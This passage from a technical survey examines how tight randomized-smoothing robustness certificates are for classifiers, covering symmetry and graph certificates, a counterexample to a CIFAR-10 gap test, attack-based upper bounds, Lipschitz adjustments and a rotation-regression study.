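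Using symmetry thus certified robustness to many more attacks on these datasets, but hardly increased the ℓ2 radius. The restricted search still does not give the optimal certificate, because it includes every rotation-invariant classifier with the same p. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the approach to tasks where the correct output changes along with the input, such as predicting forces that rotate with a molecule.

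### Other structure one can verify

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph by passing messages along its edges. In a two-layer network, a node's prediction depends only on nodes at most two edges away. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses this limited range to certify predictions against an attacker who controls entire nodes. The noise randomly deletes edges and masks the features of nodes. If no message from an attacked node reaches the node being classified, the attack cannot change the vote.

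Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.3 and masks each node with probability 0.5. An attacker controls one node, connected to the target by a single path of two edges. The node's message reaches the target with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245, so the attack can lower the vote share by at most 0.245. A certificate that ignored the message passing could use only the masking probability, so it would have to allow for a drop of 0.5. With two classes and p = 0.9, only the first bound certifies the prediction. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) shows that the same bound works in a scheme that adds noise to only some of the nodes.

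Khilji and colleagues use verified geometry for classifiers that discard some noisy copies. In one example with σ = 1, the filter keeps only copies with heights between 0.9 and 1, which get one label, and between −1 and −0.9, which get the other. The prediction changes at height zero, so an input at height −0.1 has a true radius of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total, as described earlier, gives a valid radius of 0.041. Proving that the kept copies never spread out more than the original noise raises this to 0.095.

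A certificate can also use a limit on how fast the network's output changes, as in the work by Delattre and colleagues covered in the next section.

### Generality and false assumptions

The single-noise certificate covers every classifier with the same p, which makes it pessimistic but easy to use. As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, the bound is the same whatever the model's architecture, so a new network needs no new proof. At the other extreme, methods that analyse a model's structure and weights work efficiently only for a limited class of models, according to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025). The tree algorithm belongs with these methods, since it needs the whole tree. The symmetry and message-passing certificates each need only one fact about the model, so each covers a large family of networks.

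If that fact is false, the certificate is invalid. In the single-point example, if h were a half-plane instead of a rotation-invariant classifier, its true radius would be 0.84σ, not the certified 1.46σ. Even rare exceptions to the symmetry matter, because an attack can make them common, as with the slightly wrong guess at a decision region in the previous section.

Testing a model on rotated inputs is therefore not enough. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) measured how much rotation changed the internal representations of ten point-cloud networks. On ModelNet40, they detected no change in RIConv and RIConv++, two networks designed to be rotation-invariant. This result is consistent with exact invariance, but the certificate requires the same class for every rotation of every noisy cloud, and only a proof based on the architecture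 can guarantee that.

Building symmetry into a classifier can also make its smoothed version worse. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the three rotation-invariant networks were among the least robust to Gaussian noise on four of five datasets. Aligning each cloud to its principal axes before classification, which is how Schuchardt and Günnemann obtained rotation invariance, similarly reduced robustness. If the noise lowered p from 0.9 to 0.8, the certified radius would shrink by 0.44σ, far more than the restricted search adds on clouds of realistic size.

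This cost may be avoidable. Chowdhury and colleagues trained the networks to keep their representations stable under rotation, noise and missing points. RIConv++ then tied with the best standard network at 82.3% accuracy on a separate set of corruptions.

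## Trained image classifiers: estimating the gap from outside

The optimal certificate of a deep image network can't be computed in practice. Lee and colleagues could try every attack only because their attacks changed one or two black-and-white pixels. For ordinary images, the evidence is indirect. Researchers can measure the vote share under a second noise and look for a pattern that an exact certificate would rule out. They can also attack the smoothed classifier and compare the shortest successful attack with the certified radius.

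### The CIFAR-10 test

Ettedgui and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on uniform noise, with radii of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For each image, they measured the vote share at the training radius and at a radius 0.05 larger. The share was higher at the larger radius for nearly half of the correctly classified images. They took this to suggest that the single-noise certificate underestimates those images' robustness.

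The inference depends on their Proposition 1, which concerns noise drawn uniformly from a ball around x. By this proposition, the single-noise certificate at radius r is lower than the optimal certificate for attacks of size ε unless the vote share keeps decreasing as the ball's radius grows from r to r + ε.

The usual worst-case classifier under uniform noise returns class 0 everywhere outside the original ball. Enlarging the ball therefore adds only class 0 points, so the share of class 1 must fall. If the share rises instead, h returns class 1 somewhere outside the original ball and cannot be this classifier.

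However, h can have an exact certificate without being this classifier. An attack shifts the ball in one direction, so the ball gains one crescent and loses another. If h returns class 0 throughout the gained crescent and class 1 throughout the lost one, the attack lowers the probability of class 1 by as much as the single-noise certificate allows, whatever h returns elsewhere outside the original ball. The proof covers only the worst-case classifier whose class 1 region lies entirely inside the original ball, and omits all the others that reach the same minimum probability.

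### A counterexample

The following counterexample and the repaired version after it are original. In two dimensions, let the noise ball have radius 1, and let h return class 0 only in the crescent that the ball newly covers when an attack shifts x by 0.5. The vote share at x is 1. The crescent has 31.5% of the ball's area, so the single-noise certificate is 0.685. The attack lowers the vote share to 0.685, so the two certificates agree and ν is zero.

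| Noise radius | Vote share of class 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 1.2 | 0.890 |
| 1.42 | 0.855 |
| 1.5 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.965 |

The share falls while the growing ball takes in the thick part of the crescent. It then rises, because the crescent tapers off and most of the newly added space is class 1. The rise begins before the radius reaches 1.5, within the range that Proposition 1 covers, so the proposition would wrongly imply a gap. The same happens in every higher dimension. The share falls all the way to r + ε only in one dimension, where the crescent is an interval that makes up half of the added space.

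For images the size of CIFAR-10's, a vote share of 0.9 under uniform noise on a ball of radius r gives a certified radius of only 0.019r. An attack of that length shifts the ball so that it covers a new crescent. Suppose the base classifier h returns class 0 throughout that crescent and on a tenth of the original ball, within the part the old and new balls share, and class 1 everywhere else. The attack then ties the vote, so the true radius equals the certified one.

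| Noise radius | Vote share of class 1 |
|---|---|
| r | 0.900 |
| 1.0002r | 0.853 |
| 1.0005r | 0.906 |
| 1.001r | 0.977 |
| 1.067r | almost 1 |

The last row corresponds to the smallest relative step in the CIFAR-10 test, from 0.75 to 0.80. The test would therefore count this image as underestimated, even though all of its radius is proved.

### A version that holds

Proposition 1 becomes correct if it is restricted to successful certificates and to the region just outside the original ball. If the certificate for attacks of size ε is successful and exact, then for some attack the newly covered crescent is entirely class 0. This crescent touches the part of the ball's surface that lies more than ε/2 from x in the direction of the attack.

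The overlap of the two balls, 1 − κ, equals the probability that a noisy copy lands more than ε/2 from x in either direction. Surface points lie farther out than interior ones, so the crescent touches at least (1 − κ)/2 of the surface. Success means p − κ exceeds 1/2, so class 0 fills less than 1/2 − κ of the original ball. Class 0 is therefore more common just outside the ball than inside it, so widening the ball slightly must lower the share of class 1.

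If the share does not fall immediately beyond r, no successful certificate at that image is exact. The same holds at the attack size where the certificate equals one half, so the true radius is strictly larger than the certified one.

This suggests a better test. The classifier in the last table has as little class 0 outside the ball as an exact certified radius permits at p = 0.9. Any other image with p = 0.9 and an exact certified radius would have a share of at most 0.853 at 1.0002r, so a clearly higher measured share would show that some of the radius goes unproved. With 100,000 noisy copies the standard error is about 0.001, which makes the difference easy to detect. The steps in the CIFAR-10 test were more than 300 times as large.

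### What the CIFAR-10 result shows

The step of 0.05 is large compared with anything the single-noise certificate can prove at this dimension. The last column of the next table gives the single-noise certificate of a classifier that always returns the same class, which is the highest certificate any classifier can have.

| Training radius | Second radius | Increase | Largest certifiable attack | Highest possible certificate at ε = 0.05 |
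|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 20% | 0.006 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 7% | 0.018 | 0.065 |

Applying Proposition 1 to a rise measured 0.05 farther out requires an ε above 0.05, and the single-noise certificate fails for every classifier at that attack size. So even if the proposition were true, it would establish a positive ν only at attack sizes where certification was already impossible.

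The two noises also sample separate regions. In 3,072 dimensions, noise from a ball of radius 0.80 lands inside the ball of radius 0.75 with probability about 10⁻⁸⁶. After the longest certifiable attack, almost all the noise is still within 0.2% of its original distance from x. An attack would have to be about 0.17, 0.23 or 0.28 long, for the three networks in order, to move typical noise as far out as the second ball.

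A rise is therefore weak evidence that the network still returns the right class at distances that matter for attacks 15 to 27 times longer than the certificate can cover. The evidence is weak because the vote share averages over all directions, while an attacker needs only one direction in which the network returns the wrong class.

Sampling error could produce part of the result. Ettedgui and colleagues define the proportion using exact vote shares, but a test can only estimate them. If an image's two true shares were almost equal, the second estimate would be higher about half the time, apart from ties. A proportion near one half is therefore hard to interpret without a confidence interval for each image.

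The test can also miss gaps. If every noisy copy gets the same class under both noises, the share does not rise, so the test does not count the image, even though the certificate underestimates robustness most for a constant classifier. A falling share does not show that the certificate is exact either. For a flat boundary at distance 0.035r, widening the noise by 7% lowers the share from 0.973 to 0.965, but the true radius is about 1.5 times the certified one.

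There is also some doubt about the shape of the noise. Proposition 1 concerns noise that fills a ball, but the uniform-noise classifiers for which Yang and colleagues report record results were built to resist ℓ1 attacks, and their noise fills a cube. Switching to a cube would change little for ℓ2 attacks. The largest certifiable attack would be about 2.5% of the cube's half-width instead of 2.4% of the ball's radius, and the repaired proposition would still hold. The proposition would fail for ℓ1 attacks because the worst one changes a single pixel value. The newly covered region therefore borders only one of the cube's 6,144 faces, and filling it with class 0 need not lower the share.

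The test therefore does not show how large ν is or that half of the images have a gap. The limit on the certified radius is better evidence that these networks have a gap. For the network trained at 0.75, no image can have a certified radius above 0.018 under ball noise. Changing one colour value of one pixel by five brightness levels out of 255 would exceed that radius. It would be surprising if many smoothed predictions were that fragile.

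### Attacks as upper bounds

If an attack of length A changes the smoothed prediction, the true radius is at most A. A valid certificate gives a lower bound R, so at most A − R of the true radius is unproved. Thibault Maho, Teddy Furon and Erwan Le Merrer examined smoothed classifiers under attack in 2022, and Delattre and colleagues cite their work for finding a notable gap between certified and empirical robustness.

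Besides missing information, the difference A − R includes sampling loss and the loss from the shortcut for the runner-up class, if the certificate uses it. It also includes any weakness of the attack, which is not a loss of robustness. It excludes the limits of the smoothed classifier, provided that A and R describe the same smoothed classifier.

In practice, both the certified lower bound and the attack's upper bound can be wrong. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that the certificate's proof assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them. In a simple example, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point that has an adversarial example at distance 0.8. They also show how to exploit rounding to obtain false certificates on CIFAR-10. An attack's perturbation may appear to succeed only because of the particular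 noisy copies used to evaluate it. If a test on fresh noisy copies confirms the changed prediction, the perturbation's size is an upper bound with a stated confidence.

A weak attack exaggerates the gap because it finds a long perturbation where a shorter one would have worked. For example, a linear classifier's certified and true radii are equal under Gaussian noise, so the actual gap is zero. But if an attack perturbs the input at an angle of 60° to the shortest route to the boundary, the perturbation must be twice as long to reach it, and the true radius would appear to be twice the certified one.

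Smoothed classifiers are particularly hard to attack well because the attacker has to estimate the best direction from noisy copies of the input. The next table shows how much this matters for a linear classifier with p = 0.8 and inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. The attacker subtracts the average vote from the hard votes to reduce the error, uses the result to estimate the gradient, and then moves in a straight line.

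| Noisy copies used for the gradient | Typical angle from the best direction | Apparent ratio of true to certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83° | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 68° | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 38° | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 14° | 1.03 |

The correct ratio is 1 in every row. An attack with many steps averages out some of the error, and one that uses the network's scores instead of its votes can often get a better gradient estimate from the same number of copies. Still, a reported ratio of two or three means little unless the reader knows how thorough the attack was.

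### How many images a better certificate could help

Certification results alone can give an upper bound on how many images the missing information affects. At attack size zero, the single-noise and optimal certificates both equal p, so an image that fails there fails for some other reason, such as a split vote or too few noisy copies. More information about h would not certify that image at a larger radius.

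Zargarbashi and colleagues report the percentage of ImageNet images certified at several radii with σ = 0.5, including misclassified images. They used a ResNet-50 with 2,000 copies per image, and a vision transformer with 10,000 copies and a denoising step before classification.

| Radius | Transformer, certified | Loss since radius 0 | ResNet-50, certified | Loss since radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
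| 0 | 91.81% | 0 | 78.79% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 78.96% | 12.85 | 64.91% | 13.88 |
| 0.50 | 68.44% | 23.37 | 54.65% | 24.14 |
| 0.75 | 59.77% | 32.04 | 45.54% | 33.25 |

With the same copies and the same handling of the runner-up, the optimal certificate could raise the transformer's figure at radius 0.5 by at most 23.37 percentage points. The real benefit would be smaller, because some of the images in that gap are certainly vulnerable and others may fail at 0.5 only because of sampling loss. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the certificate as sound but not complete, meaning that a failure to certify does not imply that an attack exists. Separating the vulnerable images from the merely unproved ones would require a strong attack on each.

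### A limit on how fast the scores change

Delattre and colleagues try to explain the gap between certificates and attacks by taking the network's Lipschitz constant into account. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most Lt. Their Theorem 2 applies this limit to a base model that gives each class a score between 0 and 1. The smoothed classifier averages these scores instead of counting votes. The theorem adds nothing for hard votes, which have no finite Lipschitz constant because they jump at every decision boundary.

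Without the limit, the worst case is the familiar half-space, where the score drops from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary. The limit forces the score to fall along a ramp of width 1/L instead. The proof uses optimal control theory to show that this ramp gives the steepest possible change in the average score.

For two classes, the resulting radius R satisfies a simple equation:

p = P(G + U < R),

where G is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and U is uniform between −1/(2L) and 1/(2L). The limit thus has the same effect as a little extra noise, and the radius is approximately

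Φ⁻¹(p) √(σ² + 1/(12L²)).

With σ = 0.12 and L = 4, the values Delattre and colleagues use as an illustration, an average score of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.180 instead of 0.154.

They estimated L for two kinds of CIFAR-10 network by searching for the steepest change near an input. LiResNet is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, while ResNet-110 is a standard network. The last two columns of the next table show how much the radius would grow, according to the approximate formula, if these estimates held everywhere.

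| Network | Training noise | Estimated L | Increase at σ = 0.12 | Increase at σ equal to the training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| LiResNet | 0.50 | 4.8 | 12% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.50 | 19 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 18% | 0.3% |

The increase is noticeable only when the smoothing noise is much weaker than the training noise, as in the main experiment, where a LiResNet was trained with noise of 0.5 and smoothed with noise of 0.12. For a standard network smoothed with the noise it was trained on, the limit would account for almost none of a gap of two or more.

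The estimates also can't serve as proofs, because a search can miss the steepest point, which tends to make L too small and the radius too large. Delattre and colleagues estimated L only within a distance of 0.15 from the input, but at σ = 0.12 a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lands 6.7 away, and the theorem needs the limit to hold there too. They present the adjusted radius as an approximation that helps explain the gap, not as a guarantee.

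Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a rigorous constant. For the LiResNet trained at noise level 0.5, this product is 6, which would increase the radius by about 8% at σ = 0.12. For the ResNet-110 trained at the same noise level, the product is nearly 10 billion, which gives no increase.

### What their attack comparison includes

In the main experiment, the Lipschitz adjustment brought certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) run for 40 steps, each of which moves the input in the most damaging direction and then brings it back within the allowed distance.

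Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that they should ideally have attacked the smoothed classifier directly or used a stronger attack, so the empirical robustness they report is probably somewhat too high. A perturbation designed for the base network may not be the best one against the smoothed classifier. If the accuracy under attack describes the base network itself, the comparison also includes the change in robustness that smoothing causes, and the certified and empirical results no longer bound the same true radius from below and above.

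Sampling also accounts for some of the difference. The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence bound that works for scores as well as votes, with the permitted error divided among ten classes. Even if the winning class scored 1 on every copy, the lower bound on its average score would be only about 0.9977, which limits the ordinary certified radius to about 2.8σ, or 0.34. An image that is robust far beyond that radius would show a gap no matter how much information about the network the certificate used.

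In a separate experiment, Delattre and colleagues tested their method of grouping the rare classes. The method uses 100 initial copies to form the groups. The winner and the runner-up each get their own group, and the rest start out together. As long as the combined group has more votes than the runner-up, the method keeps taking out the group's most frequent class. It then draws 10,000 new copies and computes one bound per group.

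The benefit is modest. In the earlier example with vote shares of 0.45 and 0.20, exact shares give a radius of 0.36σ. With 10,000 copies and a permitted error of 0.001, the radius falls to about 0.295σ when we divide the error among 1,000 classes and to about 0.311σ when we divide it among five groups. Delattre and colleagues report slightly larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 and note that the improved intervals do not fully explain the gap.

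### A measured ratio for a regression network

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* reports an average ratio between attack-based and certified radii, but for a model that predicts a number rather than a class. The network estimates the angle by which an MNIST digit has been rotated, and an attack succeeds if it moves the smoothed prediction by more than 10°. The certificate uses the range of possible angles as well as the mean, variance and gradient length.

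The study used PGD to search for the shortest successful attack on each of 100 test images at σ = 0.5. It narrowed the radius down by bisection, restarting the attack five times at each candidate radius. For 82 images, the average certified radius was 0.146 and the average attack-based radius was 0.504. The per-image ratio of attack-based to certified radius had a mean of 3.41 and a median of 3.48, and most ratios were between 2 and 5.

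The search reached its limit of 5.0 on the other 18 images, which the study excluded from the averages. A perturbation of that length could turn 25 pixels from black to white. A change that large should usually be able to shift an estimated angle by 10°, so the search probably failed on at least some of these images. If all 18 had certified radii near the average and were counted at the search limit, their ratios would be about 34 and the overall mean would rise from 3.4 to about 9. The median would change much less, so it is the better summary.

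If PGD misses the worst perturbation, the attack-based radius will be too large. The study's discussion of its limitations incorrectly states that the radius may be too small. For a smoothed prediction that changes at a constant rate in one direction, an attack 73° away from that direction would give an attack-based radius 3.4 times the certified radius, even if the certificate were exact.

Two images had ratios below 1, at 0.39 and 0.65, so an attack succeeded inside the certified radius. The study attributes this to errors in the estimated variance and gradient. Its confidence intervals are approximate and become accurate only as the number of copies grows. The attack may also have overfit to its noise, because it reused the same noise for the 2,000 copies at every step of the search.

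Two smaller mismatches affect the ratio. The attack had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, while the certificate covers every perturbation of a given length, so the attack could not try some of the perturbations the certificate covers. The search averaged angles around a circle, treating −175° and 175° as close together, while the certificate used an ordinary average. For predictions near 180°, the two radii therefore describe different smoothed models.

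The ratio reflects missing information, sampling loss and the weakness of the attack. The runner-up shortcut doesn't contribute because there are no classes. Sampling loss probably contributes little. In a check on one face image from the study's age-estimation experiment, 5,000 copies gave a certified radius within 0.5% of the value from 10,000. The study compares its ratio with the factor of two or more reported for classifiers, but a certificate for a 10° change in an average guarantees something different from one for a majority vote.

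The study also compared two certificates for the same smoothed network without using the attack, so a weakness in the attack cannot explain the difference between them. At the same noise level, the average radius over all 100 images was 0.059 for the certificate without the gradient and 0.156 for the one with it. Apart from sampling effects, the certificate without the gradient missed at least 62% of the radius that could be proved by also measuring the gradient.

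For image classifiers, the same comparison gives a much lower minimum for the gap, since double sampling raised average certified radii by only 5% to 11%. Attacks suggest that the true radius is often at least twice the certified one. The difference between those figures may reflect a great deal of unproved robustness, or mostly attacks too weak to find the shortest perturbation.
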